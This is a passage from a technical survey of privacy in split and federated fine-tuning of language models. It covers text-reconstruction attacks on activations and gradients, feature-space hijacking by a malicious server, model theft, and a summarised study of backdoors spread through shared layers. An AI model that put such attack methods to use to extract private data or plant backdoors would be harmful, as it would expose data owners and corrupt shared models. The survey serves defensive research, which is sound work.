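3. The client runs $h_B$ through part C, which predicts the next token at every position. It compares the predictions with the real text to get the error $L$, works backwards through part C and sends the server the gradient $\partial L / \partial h_B$.
4. The server works backwards through part B and returns $\partial L / \partial h_A$, which the client uses to update part A.

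Each of these messages contains 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a 1,000-token document generates about 33 MB of traffic per step.

### Why the last block and the labels stay with the client

A language model is trained to predict the next token, so its labels are the input text shifted by one token. If the input is "The biopsy was", the labels are "biopsy was positive". Liu and colleagues point out that a server holding the labels would in effect hold the text. The client therefore has to hold the end of the model and compute the error itself.

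Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safely Learning with Private Data*, had already used this arrangement in FL-GLM, the forerunner of FedSEA-LLaMA. They split the 28-block ChatGLM-6B model and left the first and last blocks with the client. The older FedBERT scheme gave clients only the embedding and output layers, and Zheng and colleagues worried that the server could reconstruct text from the embedding gradients. They also encrypted the traffic with RSA public-key encryption. This stops other clients from reading the activations, but not the server, which has to decrypt them to use them. FL-GLM averaged 79.1 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, against 79.6 for ordinary centralized training.

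The labels still affect the gradient that the client sends in step 3. Let $z$ be the vector that enters the model's output layer at some position, and let $w_v$ be the output layer's vector for token $v$. If the model gives each token $v$ the probability $p_v$, and the true next token is $y$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \sum_v p_v\, w_v - w_y$$

The sum is an average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's predictions, and the last term is the true token's vector. Anyone who knows the token vectors can reverse the sign of the gradient and look for the token whose vector fits it best. The server receives this gradient only after it has passed back through part C, which makes the signal harder to read but does not remove it.

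Zhang and colleagues argue that the noise in $h_A$ protects the gradients too, because all later calculations depend on $h_A$. But the noise changes only the predictions $p_v$, not which token is correct, so $w_y$ stays exact. They tried adding noise directly to the gradients, but this often made training collapse.

### Accuracy, speed and an attack that failed anyway

FedSEA-LLaMA was about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning on most tasks. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, it answered exactly right 80.7% of the time, against 80.9% for the undivided model. The share of exact answers fell most on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test, from 50.1% to 48.0%.

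The main savings in communication come from not sending data the server can rebuild or has already stored. FL-GLM sent an attention mask, a table that marks which tokens the model may use when it processes each token. For 2,000 tokens, the table has 4 million entries. Zhang and colleagues send only the length of the text and the amount of padding, and the server rebuilds the table from these. This cut the average time per token by 87.6%. When the finished model generates text, both sides also store their intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the client sends one new vector at a time. With a 4,000-token query, this made generation 8.2 times faster. Training still requires all four large messages.

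The noise can sharply reduce accuracy. With one block in part A, the activations had an average size of about 0.02. Noise of the same size reduced exact answers on MultiRC from 40.8% to 38.1%, and noise of 0.1 reduced them to 8.2%. With three blocks in part A, noise of 0.1 reduced them only to 34.1%. Activations grow larger as they pass through more blocks, so the same noise affects the answers less, but it should also hide less.

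To test privacy, Zhang and colleagues assumed that one client secretly gives its text to the server. The server uses this text to train a decoder that turns activations back into words, then tries the decoder on another client's activations. The decoder's output had almost nothing in common with the real text. It scored 0.051 without noise and 0.050 with it, on a scale where 1 means that all pairs of neighbouring words match. Because the attack failed even without noise, the test is no evidence that the noise protects anyone.

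I would put more weight on what the attacker was not allowed to know.

The server in this test had the design of part A but not its parameters. A real model owner would normally have supplied part A, and anyone can download the original parameters of LLaMA2.

### Reading the text with the public weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's parameters only slightly, so the original version of the client's layers is a good approximation of the current one. According to Liu and colleagues, the BiSR attack was the first to exploit this similarity together with both activations and gradients. It uses the original weights to train a network that turns activations back into text, then refines that text until it also matches the gradients.

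Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, measured how much gradients contribute to text leakage. They split GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers, into two parts, fine-tuned ten copies, and then tried to reconstruct 256 private passages of 32 tokens each. Their attacker only watches the traffic and has neither the labels nor the server's layers, so it knows less than a real server would.

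The attacker first runs 32 public passages through its own copy of the client's layers and fits a linear map from activations back to token vectors. For each position in a private passage, the map gives a list of 32 likely tokens. The attacker then builds the text from left to right, running the candidates through its copy of the layers and keeping the two partial texts whose activations best match the real ones. A stronger attacker also sees the gradients and fills half of each list with tokens suggested by the gradient at the previous position.

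*LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) reports the same experiment for two split points. In the table, "public" means that the attacker used the downloadable layers, and "trained" means that it had the client's fine-tuned layers.

| Client's layers | Attacker's copy | Tokens recovered, without and with gradients | Passages recovered exactly, without and with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | Public | 97.39%, 98.29% | 43.13%, 55.51% |
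| First 3 | Trained | 97.81%, 98.72% | 51.41%, 66.13% |
| First 6 | Public | 94.20%, 97.38% | 13.71%, 37.77% |
| First 6 | Trained | 94.81%, 98.27% | 20.23%, 58.55% |

The gradients improve token recovery only a little but exact passage recovery a lot, because a passage with even one wrong token is not an exact match. If errors were independent, an attacker who gets 94.2% of tokens right would recover $0.942^{32}$, or about 15%, of 32-token passages exactly. At 97.4%, the figure would be about 43%. When the attacker received the gradients of a different passage, token recovery fell to 93.91%, so the improvement came from information in the gradients.

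GPT-2 is far smaller than LLaMA2-7B, and the client in this experiment added no noise. But FedSEA-LLaMA leaves the client only one to three of 32 blocks at the start of the model, and the earlier split leaked more in the GPT-2 tests.

Protecting the gradients alone made almost no difference, since the attacker could recover 94% of tokens from the activations. With noise a tenth as large as the gradients, or with each gradient value rounded to eight bits, the attacker still recovered 97.3%. Blending each activation with a decoy from an earlier batch limited exact recovery to at most 1.48% of passages, but the attacker still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens and about half to two-thirds of the names. The blending also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 27% to 32%.

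Formulaic text is easier to recover. A simpler attack on the activations recovered 63% of tokens from Wikipedia passages and every token from artificial clinical notes written from templates. Real clinical notes vary more, although many hospital letters and forms also follow templates.

### How the returned gradient exposed the decoys

A system can also send decoys as separate rows among the real ones, where a row is the vector for one token. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, September 2026) examined a system that worked this way. The system had passed its privacy test, which covered only the activations.

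The system used Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 28 layers. A trusted computer kept the text, the labels and both ends of the model. An untrusted cloud computer took the place of 11 middle layers, although it trained a small substitute with about 100 parameters, not the real layers. The trusted computer protected its activations in several ways:

- It compressed each row to 64 numbers.
- It mixed 32 real rows with 48 decoys taken from earlier training data.
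- It rotated and reordered the rows using secrets that changed with every request.
- It limited the length of each row to 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.35.

If noise is added to each of the 64 numbers separately, its total length is about 2.8, nearly three times the maximum length of the row. The cloud's replies were clipped and noised in the same way, but the gradient that the trusted computer then sent to the cloud, as in step 3 of FedSEA-LLaMA, had no clipping or noise.

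Decoys do not count towards the training error, so their gradients were exactly zero. The cloud could find the real rows just by discarding the rows of zeros. This worked on all 4,096 batches in each of nine training runs.

Even after finding the real rows, an attacker could recover few of their tokens. Always guessing the most common token is right 5% to 6% of the time. Using the gradients, Politis and Pappas beat this baseline by 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points. An attacker who used only the activations, but already knew which rows were real, beat it by 0.50 to 0.87 points. Most of the recoverable content was therefore in the activations, and the gradients mainly helped identify the real rows.

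This version also damaged the language model more than its designers' limit allowed, so nobody would want to deploy it. Politis and Pappas repeated the test with only four middle layers in the cloud, which kept the damage within the limit. The table shows by how many percentage points the attacks beat the constant guess, with three runs per row and a pass mark of 1.0. The figures are upper confidence limits, so even a useless attack scores a little above zero.

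| Protection | Activations only | Activations and gradient | Decoys exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient unprotected, private text | 0.41 to 0.57 | 1.77 to 2.18 | In every batch |
| Gradient unprotected, public text | 0.39 to 0.77 | 1.44 to 1.63 | In every batch |
| Gradient clipped and noised | 0.41 to 0.42 | 0.48 | In no batch |
| No protection at all | 9.5 to 10.7 | 33.9 to 34.0 | Not applicable |

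Limiting each row of the gradient to a length of 0.01 and adding noise in proportion fixed this, because decoys no longer had gradients of zero. The change increased the model's prediction error by about 0.01, against a limit of 0.35 for the whole system. Gradient noise helped here, unlike in the GPT-2 experiment, partly because the activations were already well protected and the gradient was the weak point.

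The leak was modest. The attacks identified some common tokens but no rare ones, and Politis and Pappas did not reconstruct any sentences. The runs with the fix lasted only 2,000 steps on a small model, and nobody tested an attacker who combines observations from many steps. The zeros are also a flaw specific to this system. FedSEA-LLaMA has no decoys to expose, but its client sends the same kind of gradient to the server, and its privacy test covered only the activations.

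### Feature-space hijacking

A malicious server can make the client's layers reveal more than they otherwise would. In feature-space hijacking, it trains those layers to produce activations that it already knows how to invert.

The server starts with public data that resembles the client's. It trains an encoder, which turns this data into activations, and a decoder, which turns the activations back into data. It also trains a discriminator, $D$, to estimate the probability that a set of activations came from its own encoder and not from the client. When the client sends its activations $A$, the server ignores the real task and returns the gradient of

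$$\log\big(1 - D(A)\big)$$

The client reduces this quantity, believing that it is reducing the training error. Its layers gradually learn to imitate the server's encoder, and the server can then recover the private data by running the client's activations through its own decoder.

In FedSEA-LLaMA, the server could falsify the gradient it returns in step 4, but the client computes the error itself and might notice that the model had stopped improving. The client also trains only small adapters in a few blocks, which may limit how far the server can steer it. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists hijacking among the attacks that researchers have not designed for or tested on large language models, so it is uncertain whether hijacking would work on them.

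SplitGuard's wrong-label check can catch the basic attack, but newer versions are harder to detect. Liu and colleagues describe one, SIA, that trains on the real task at the same time. Another, SplitSpy, keeps a separate honest model to identify the client's deliberately mislabelled examples by their unusually high errors. It returns honest gradients for those examples and false ones for the rest.

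Encryption can stop the server from seeing the activations at all. In *Make Split, not Hijack* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2024), the client hides its activations behind a random mask. Two servers then compute the remaining layers using function secret sharing, which divides a function into two parts that reveal nothing on their own. The model reached more than 96% accuracy on recognizing handwritten digits, a much simpler task than language modeling. The protection depends on the two servers not combining their parts.

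According to *LightSplit* (2026), a passive attack called SDAR reconstructs data as well as hijacking does, even though the attacker returns only unaltered gradients. The attacker trains a substitute for the client's layers.

### Substitutes for the client's layers

A server with a good substitute can run the complete model without the client, and can use it to reconstruct the client's data. The simplest method needs examples whose inputs and activations the server both knows. If $f$ is the client's part of the model and $\hat{f}$ the substitute, the server minimises

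$$\sum_x \big\lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \big\rVert^2$$

Liu and colleagues describe a less demanding method, PCAT, in which the server connects the substitute to the real server layers and trains it on a small dataset of its own. The server does this during the real training, so the substitute follows the client's layers as they change.

In response, *Model Rake* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives each client two versions of its layers. A secret rule permanently assigns each record to one version. During training, the client pushes the activations of the two versions apart and keeps those of each version close together. A server that fits one substitute to all the records then has to imitate two conflicting functions.

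For a simple linear case, Zhang, Yan and colleagues prove that the substitute ends up halfway between them. Let the two versions be matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$, and let $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe the spread of the records assigned to each. The best single substitute $A$ satisfies

$$(A - A_1)\,\Sigma_1 + (A - A_2)\,\Sigma_2 = 0$$

If the two groups of records have the same spread, then $A = (A_1 + A_2)/2$. For example, if one version multiplies a value by 2 and the other by −2, the substitute multiplies it by 0 and loses it.

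The tests used four clients, each holding different features of the same records, and a curious server that held the labels and a tenth of the data for its attack. The "informed" server knew there were two versions and trained two substitutes, but did not know which version each record went to. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Real model, without and with the defence | Stolen model, no defence | Stolen model, with the defence | Stolen model, informed server |
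|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover (7 classes) | 80.41, 80.34 | 78.99 | 36.87 | 33.32 |
| Particle physics (2 classes) | 79.97, 79.57 | 79.84 | 52.78 | 51.03 |
| Rice types (2 classes) | 98.98, 98.85 | 98.72 | 53.63 | 58.83 |
| Bank customers (2 classes) | 86.72, 86.69 | 86.29 | 48.66 | 57.02 |

With the defence, the stolen models did little better than chance on the two-class datasets, and training took about 8% longer. Adding noise to the activations was much less effective, leaving the stolen forest-cover model with 72.82% accuracy.

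A possible weakness is that the client makes the two sets of activations as different as it can, so a server might be able to sort them into two groups and fit a substitute to each. The tests also used three-layer networks on tabular data. With a language model, the client would need memory for two copies of its blocks, and the server would already have the original weights as a starting point.

For language models, a more direct defence is to make the client's layers differ from the public version. DualGuard, described by Liu and colleagues, does this by training the layers locally before the collaboration starts, then keeps them different throughout. This makes the downloaded copy less useful for interpreting both the activations and the gradients.

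### What keeping the text local guarantees

FedSEA-LLaMA keeps the text local, which guarantees that the server does not receive the documents or labels directly. This does not mathematically limit what the server can infer, and FedSEA-LLaMA states no differential-privacy guarantee for its noise that would set such a limit. The risk also continues after training. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) studies the same client-server-client split when the model is in use, and its attacks target both the user's prompts and the model's answers without using gradients.

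The split protects the model owner more than the data owner, because clients never receive part B. But if the model started from public weights, the only secret in part B is what fine-tuning added. Politis and Pappas recommend that the data owner treat everything a split model sends as being as sensitive as the text itself. So a hospital that could not legally send its notes to a cloud provider should not assume that it may send the activations.

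## FedSlice: each participant receives one slice of the server's model

FedSlice avoids sending activations by using ordinary federated training, except that no participant downloads the owner's full model. Instead, the server assembles a smaller working network for each participant from pieces of the full model.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed *FedSlice* for companies that pay people to train a model on their own private data. Because these participants are there for the money, they don't need the finished model and the company can withhold it. The scheme would not suit hospitals that join a federation to get a better model.

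Zhang, Li and colleagues assume that some participants are malicious, because a company that recruits many strangers can hardly check who they are. They assume that the server is honest, because a reputable company that abused the data would risk its good name and a heavy penalty. FedSlice therefore gives data owners no protection from the server, which reads every participant's trained slice and could try gradient inversion on it.

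### How the server builds slices and merges them

The company starts with an ordinary network, the template. It gives each layer several parallel versions, called branches, which have the same design but different weights. The experiments used ten per layer. After each layer comes a fusion layer, which averages the branches' outputs and rescales the result with batch normalisation, a standard operation that keeps values in a steady range. If $f_{j,i}$ is branch $i$ of layer $j$, and there are $n$ branches, the server's model computes

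$$h_j = \text{BN}_j\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_{j,i}(h_{j-1})\right)$$

A slice has one branch from each layer and no fusion layers. It is the same size as the template, so participants can train it with ordinary software. The server's model is about $n$ times larger.

*FedSlice* illustrates the method with three layers, three branches per layer and five participants. The server assigns the branches at random before training and never changes the assignment.

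| Participant | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 1 |
| 2 | Branch 2 | Branch 1 | Branch 3 |
| 3 | Branch 1 | Branch 3 | Branch 1 |
| 4 | Branch 3 | Branch 1 | Branch 2 |
| 5 | Branch 3 | Branch 2 | Branch 2 |

Each round then has four steps.

1. The server sends each participant the current version of their slice.
2. The participants train their slices on their own data and upload them.
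3. The server averages each branch over the participants who hold it. Participants 1 and 3 both hold branch 1 of layer 1, so if they return 0.4 and 0.6 for some weight, its new value is 0.5. Only participant 2 holds branch 2 of layer 1, so the server adopts that participant's weights unchanged.
4. The server trains the whole model on a public dataset. This adjusts the fusion layers and teaches the branches to work together. Without it, the model does not converge when participants' data is very diverse.

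Only the server has the fusion layers, the full set of branches and the assignment table.

The public dataset in the experiments was a random 5% of the same data that the participants held. A company whose public data merely resembles the private data might get worse results.

Other federated methods also send out partial models, but for different reasons. *Bridging Generalization Gap of Heterogeneous Federated Clients Using Generative Models* (2025) lists several that remove neurons or top layers from a global model so that clients can train networks of different sizes. In *FedSAC*, Wang and colleagues (2024) reward each client with a sub-model tailored to its contribution.

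### Four attacks by a single participant

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared FedSlice with ordinary federated learning under three different averaging rules. These are their overall results:

| Attack | Measure | Ordinary | FedSlice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the model | Participants' accuracy as a share of the server's | 100% | 43.45% |
| Adversarial inputs | Share that fool the server's model | Over 99% | 11.66% |
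| Membership inference | Correct guesses (chance is 50%) | 71.91% | 51.58% |
| Gradient leakage | Error of recovered images (0 is identical, 2 is noise) | 0.00012 to 0.00014 | 1.49 to 1.75 |

A free rider sends made-up updates and collects the model without doing any training. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) describes one easy method, in which the free rider subtracts the last two global models from each other and submits the difference as its own update. A free rider in ordinary federated learning gets the same model as everyone else, but in FedSlice it gets only a slice.

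The values averaged to get 43.45% range very widely. The next table shows accuracy in per cent under plain averaging, with the data divided evenly for the first three datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | FedSlice server | Average slice | Slice as share of server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwriting) | 79.82 | 81.74 | 69.19 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 51.07 | 50.52 | 12.87 | 25% |
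| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 26.50 | 26.50 | 1.32 | 5% |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 73.82 | 75.02 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Shakespeare (text) | 41.28 | 39.52 | 27.85 | 70% |
| CelebA (faces) | 88.89 | 86.03 | 53.73 | 62% |

A slice is nearly useless on CIFAR-10, where random guessing among ten classes would score 10%, but on EMNIST a free rider gets a model only 12.55 points less accurate than the company's. The two handwriting datasets used the same type of network, so the kind of task does not explain why a slice keeps 85% of the accuracy on EMNIST and 5% on the other.

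A slice probably performs badly because the server's last training step trains each layer on a normalised average of the outputs of ten branches, but inside a slice the same layer receives the raw output of a single branch.

FedSlice does nothing to identify free riders, who in this setting may care more about the payment than the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest adding a separate detector. Nakamura shows that this is difficult when clients start honestly and then stop training. If they switched after two rounds, an existing detector called WEF-defense had an average F1 score of 0.41 or less on MNIST digits. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.)

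In Nakamura's own detector, clients report how often each weight in the second-to-last layer moved more than average during training. The server calculates what a forger who copied old global models would report and looks for clients whose reports match. The detector scored at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings, assuming that free riders are a minority. It also compares clients with one another, which would be harder in FedSlice, where clients train different branches.

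An **adversarial input** looks normal to a person but contains small changes that make a model misclassify it. Unlike a backdoor, it requires no tampering with training. The attacker repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the error of a model they hold, then hopes the result also fools the target model. This works best when the two models are similar, and in ordinary federated learning they are identical.

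A slice approximates the server's model poorly, so most of the attackers' inputs failed. In nine of the 15 tests on photographs and faces, none succeeded. The attacks worked better on handwriting, with success rates of 30% or more in three of nine tests. The attackers did not try to improve their slices first.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a record, such as a patient's scan, and wants to know whether another participant trained on it. Models usually make smaller errors on their training examples than on new ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues tried four attacks, based respectively on the model's output scores, its three highest scores, its error and its gradients. Against FedSlice, none was right more than 55% of the time.

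They explain that the attacker's slice has never trained on honest participants' data, so its error is high on every record. The claim about training is not quite right, because participants share branches. With four layers of ten branches, two participants have a $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, chance of sharing at least one. A simpler explanation is that the test used only CIFAR-100, where slices were 1% to 8% accurate, and a model that inaccurate makes large errors on everything. The result may not carry over to EMNIST, where slices work fairly well.

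In a **gradient leakage** attack, another participant applies gradient inversion to the difference between two successive versions of the model they received. Under ordinary federated learning, the attack recovered almost perfect images. Results this good usually require conditions that favour the attacker, as Valadi and colleagues argue about many earlier inversion attacks.

Under FedSlice, the recovered images were close to noise. A different group of participants has changed each layer of a slice, and the server's public training has then changed every layer again, so no single set of private images would account for the changes in a slice. But each branch averages the work of fewer participants than an ordinary model does, about ten if there are 100 participants and ten branches. The two attacks tested were not designed for slices, and the smaller averages could help one that was.

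### What a better-equipped thief might do

No later attack on FedSlice appears to have been published, but research on models that run partly inside secure hardware gives reason to doubt how FedSlice measures model theft. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), whose first author also led FedSlice, examined models on phones with some layers in a protected area and the rest exposed. The attacker in that study could also download public models and query the victim model, using fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples.

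The thief's copy was 4.24 times as accurate when the whole model was exposed as when the whole model was hidden. It was still 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate when only part of the model was exposed. Zhang, Gong and colleagues say this happened because the owners trained the model before dividing it, so private knowledge could be anywhere in it. They recommend exposing only a public model and training small private parts that never leave the protected area. FedSlice cannot do this because participants have to train the part they can see.

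*Gecko* (2026) reports a similar effect. Exposing informative weights raised a thief's accuracy by 43 to 44 percentage points after 5,000 queries, even though the exposed part could not make accurate predictions by itself. The FedSlice tests measured only how a slice performs alone, so a slice with 13% accuracy could still give a thief a valuable head start, especially if the company sells access to the finished model and the thief can query it.

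### Accuracy and running cost

The server's model lost little accuracy. Relative to ordinary training, the average loss was 0.20%, 1.94% and 3.11% under the three averaging rules, and only the 3.11% loss was statistically significant. But the networks were small, and without slicing they reached only about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 25% on CIFAR-100. These 2023 results do not show how much accuracy a large modern model would lose from slicing.

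More branches make slices less useful to a thief but also make the server's model less accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 branches on EMNIST and chose 10 as a compromise.

Training with FedSlice took 14.3% longer than ordinary federated learning on CIFAR-10 and 3.7% to 33.2% longer on the other datasets. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which encryption made machine learning more than 1,000 times slower and secure hardware made it up to 36.1 times slower. They conclude that FedSlice is 877 times faster than encryption and 31.6 times faster than secure hardware, but they did not run either alternative. The comparison also favours FedSlice because the slower methods are meant to protect against a malicious server too, while FedSlice requires a trusted one.

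### Participants who pool their slices

In the five-person example, participants 2, 3 and 5 together hold all nine branches. In larger systems, more participants must collude to collect every branch. Zhang, Li and colleagues estimate that with three layers of ten branches each, it would take an average of 38.75 randomly chosen participants.

FedSlice calls this number non-trivial, but it does not grow with the federation. It is 39% of a group of 100 and about 1% of a group of 4,000. One person could also reach it with several dozen fake accounts, and FedSlice states in its threat model that identities are hard to control.

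The server's model averages its branches, so participants who pool their slices to steal it might get a working copy even with some branches missing, though nobody has measured this. A group of $m$ participants holds on average a share $1 - 0.9^m$ of the branches, which is 65% for ten people and 88% for twenty.

The group would still lack the fusion layers, but these only average and rescale. Zhang, Li and colleagues chose batch normalisation partly because the server can train it with little data. The group has its own data and could probably train the fusion layers too.

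FedSlice has no direct successor, but *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis Research, 2026) addresses a related problem. Its system trains a language model on many strangers' computers, each of which runs a few consecutive layers. The participants supply computing power instead of private data. A thief could collect every layer by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names, so the system keeps changing the layers to make old and new ones incompatible.

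Suppose one layer multiplies a value by 6 and the next multiplies it by 0.5, for a total of 3. The system picks a random number, say 2, and changes the weights to 12 and 0.25. The total is still 3, but a thief who combines the old 6 with the new 0.25 gets 1.5. The real system does this with random invertible matrices. If $V$ is the last weight matrix before the boundary and $U$ the first one after it, then

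$$V \leftarrow VT, \qquad U \leftarrow T^{-1}U$$

The product $VU$ stays the same, and the participants discard $T$ afterwards. Long and colleagues stitched together mismatched layers of a language model with about a billion parameters. Repairing the stitched model took at least 60% as much computation as training from scratch. The changes added 1.6% to training time.

This would not stop FedSlice participants who pool slices from the same round, because they still match. Long and colleagues also assume that most participants are honest, and they tested the system only in simulation on a single machine.

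### Poisoning, which FedSlice did not test

None of the four attacks is meant to corrupt the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues call defences against poisoning "orthogonal" to their method and say that the server can use a robust averaging rule, such as the median, for each branch. But these rules need enough honest participants to outnumber the attackers, and slicing divides the participants into small groups. In the five-person example, participant 2 is alone on branch 2 of layer 1, so the server has nothing to compare those weights with.

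Larger federations have a milder version of the problem. If 20% of 100 participants are malicious and each branch has exactly ten holders, the chance that at least half of a branch's holders are malicious is about 2.5%. A model with four layers of ten branches each would have about one such branch on average.

Qi, Ma and colleagues showed in *Backdoor Attack to Giant Model in Fragment-Sharing Federated Learning* (2024) that a backdoor can spread between clients that share only part of a model. Ten clients each kept a complete image network but shared only certain layers. Two malicious clients froze the rest of their networks and trained the shared layers on poisoned pictures. With three of four types of trigger, the attack success rate in honest clients' models was close to 100% within 20 rounds. With the fourth, it passed 90% by the end of training. All four failed when the attackers could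 share only the last layer.

Qi and colleagues also divided the backdoor between the two attackers. With only one attacker's layers, the backdoor usually worked less than 20% of the time, but with both attackers' layers it worked close to 100% of the time for three of the triggers. A server that checks each contribution separately could easily miss the backdoor.

The attackers had an advantage in these tests because they poisoned large blocks of layers, two of which no honest client shared. They also held the whole network, whereas a FedSlice attacker has only a slice and can't see how the server will combine it with the others. FedSlice averages each poisoned branch with nine others and then trains the whole model on public data, which might weaken a backdoor. No one has tested this, so there is no evidence that slicing makes poisoning harder, and the small groups could make it easier.

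## Offsite-tuning and FedBiOT: data owners train against a compressed stand-in

FedSlice protects a model by giving each participant too little of it to be useful, whereas in offsite-tuning the model owner hands over a weaker copy of the whole model. Xiao, Lin and Han designed the method in *Offsite-Tuning* (2023) for the owner of a large proprietary model and one customer with private data, such as a hospital. The customer trains a few of the model's real layers, using a compressed stand-in for the rest, and sends back only the trained layers.

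### One exchange, with a 24-layer model

Xiao and colleagues call the real layers the "adapter" and the stand-in the "emulator". One of their test models, OPT-1.3B, has 1.3 billion parameters in 24 layers.

1. The model owner sets aside the first two and last two layers as the adapter, $A$. This leaves 20 middle layers, $E$.
2. The owner keeps eight of the middle layers, evenly spaced and always including the first and last of them. These are layers 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 16, 19 and 22, and together they form the emulator, $E^*$.
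3. If the owner can afford it, it then trains the eight layers to imitate the original 20, a process called distillation. It runs $N$ pieces of public text through the first two layers, which gives the values $x_i$, and minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert E^*(x_i) - E(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

4. The data owner receives a 12-layer model made of $A$ and $E^*$. It trains $A$ on its private data and leaves $E^*$ unchanged.
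5. The data owner returns the trained adapter, $A'$, and the model owner puts it around the original 20 layers.

In step 4, the training error passes back through the emulator to the first two layers. The emulator therefore has to give those layers roughly the same gradients as the missing part of the model would.

The adapter consists of whole layers, with 201 million parameters in this example. A data owner can also attach LoRA matrices to those layers and train only 590,000 parameters, with almost the same result. Training this way took 6.2 GB of graphics memory, compared with 30.5 GB for fine-tuning the full model, and ran 6.5 times as fast.

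### The four scores that decide success

Xiao and colleagues evaluate the method by comparing four versions of the model. The table gives OPT-1.3B's average accuracy on eight question sets.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untuned full model | 42.5% |
| Tuned emulator (the 12 layers the data owner has after training) | 46.6% |
| Full model with the returned adapter | 49.0% |
| Full model, fine-tuned directly on the data | 49.9% |

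Here, the returned adapter improved on the untuned model, which it must do to be worth training. It also came close to direct fine-tuning, so neither side gave up much performance for privacy.

The model owner also wants the tuned emulator to score well below the full model with the returned adapter. If the two score about the same, the data owner can use the emulator and has no reason to pay for the full model. Here the gap was only 2.4 points, and the tuned emulator beat the owner's untuned model by 4.1 points. The gap ranged from 6.3 points on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, to 0.3 on RACE, a reading test. With the image model EVA, it averaged about 0.4 points over six datasets.

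### Why a better emulator gives more away

An emulator that behaves more like the missing layers trains the adapter better, but it is also a better model on its own. Distillation has both effects. The next table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Model | Tuned emulator, without and with distillation | Full model with returned adapter, without and with distillation |
|---|---|---|
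| OPT-1.3B | 18.44, 15.54 | 14.63, 13.15 |
| GPT2-XL | 30.48, 17.64 | 19.69, 14.94 |

Distillation improved the owner's final model, but it improved the emulator more. With GPT2-XL, the gap between them shrank from 10.8 to 2.7.

Xiao and colleagues chose to drop layers because the other kinds of compression they tried were worse for the model owner. Pruning, which removes small weights, and quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, both left emulators that performed almost as well as the full model.

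Without distillation, the gap between the emulator and the full model stays wide. For OPT-6.7B, a larger model, the model owner dropped 10 of the 28 middle layers and did not distill the emulator afterward. The tuned emulator's average accuracy was 35.6%, well below the untuned full model's 48.4%, while the returned adapter raised the full model to 53.0%. Xiao and colleagues lacked the computing power to fine-tune OPT-6.7B directly, so they could not measure how much accuracy they lost by using an undistilled emulator.

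### FedBiOT: many data owners and a moving emulator

FedOT extends offsite-tuning to many data owners in the simplest way, by sending them all the same adapter and emulator and averaging the adapters they return. *FedBiOT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model owner fits the emulator to public text, while the data owners may hold something quite different, such as medical notes or computer code. FedBiOT therefore keeps refitting the emulator as the adapter changes.

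They write this as one optimisation problem inside another. The clients, taken together, look for the adapter that minimises

$$\sum_{m} p_m F_m(A, E^*) + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\big\lVert A - A^{(t)}\big\rVert^2$$

where $F_m$ is the error on client $m$'s data, $p_m$ is that client's share of the data and $A^{(t)}$ is the adapter at the start of the round. The second term discourages the adapter from moving too far in one round, because the emulator was fitted to the old one. Meanwhile the server looks for the emulator that minimises, on public text,

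$$\big\lVert E^*(x) - E(x)\big\rVert^2 + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(M(x; A, E)\,\big\Vert\, M(x; A, E^*)\big)$$

The first term is the same as in ordinary distillation. The second compares the full model's final predictions, $M(x; A, E)$, with those of the compressed model. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ weight the second term in each formula.

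The server and the clients take turns training LoRA matrices, the server only in the emulator and the clients only in the adapter. In each of 500 rounds, the server trains the emulator for 10 steps and sends the changes to the clients. Each client then trains the adapter for 30 steps, and the server averages the adapters.

FedBiOT's adapter is the last two or four layers of the model, with none at the start. The error therefore doesn't have to pass back through the emulator, which roughly halves a client's computation, from 10.33 to 5.47 billion operations per token in one setting. Traffic rises from 4.2 to 14.7 MB per round because the server now sends emulator updates too, but this is still far less than the full model's 28 GB.

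Wu and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics problems. They divided the training data evenly among three clients, except for Offsite-tuning, where a single client had all of it. The table shows the percentage of 1,319 test problems solved by the tuned emulator and by the full model with the returned adapter.

| Method | A fifth of the middle layers dropped: emulator, full model | Half dropped: emulator, full model |
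|---|---|---|
| Offsite-tuning | 3.03, 9.93 | 2.27, 7.58 |
| FedOT | 2.43, 10.16 | 1.90, 7.51 |
| FedBiOT, two-layer adapter | 3.71, 15.16 | 2.05, 11.83 |
| FedBiOT, four-layer adapter | 3.41, 15.23 | 1.82, 14.03 |

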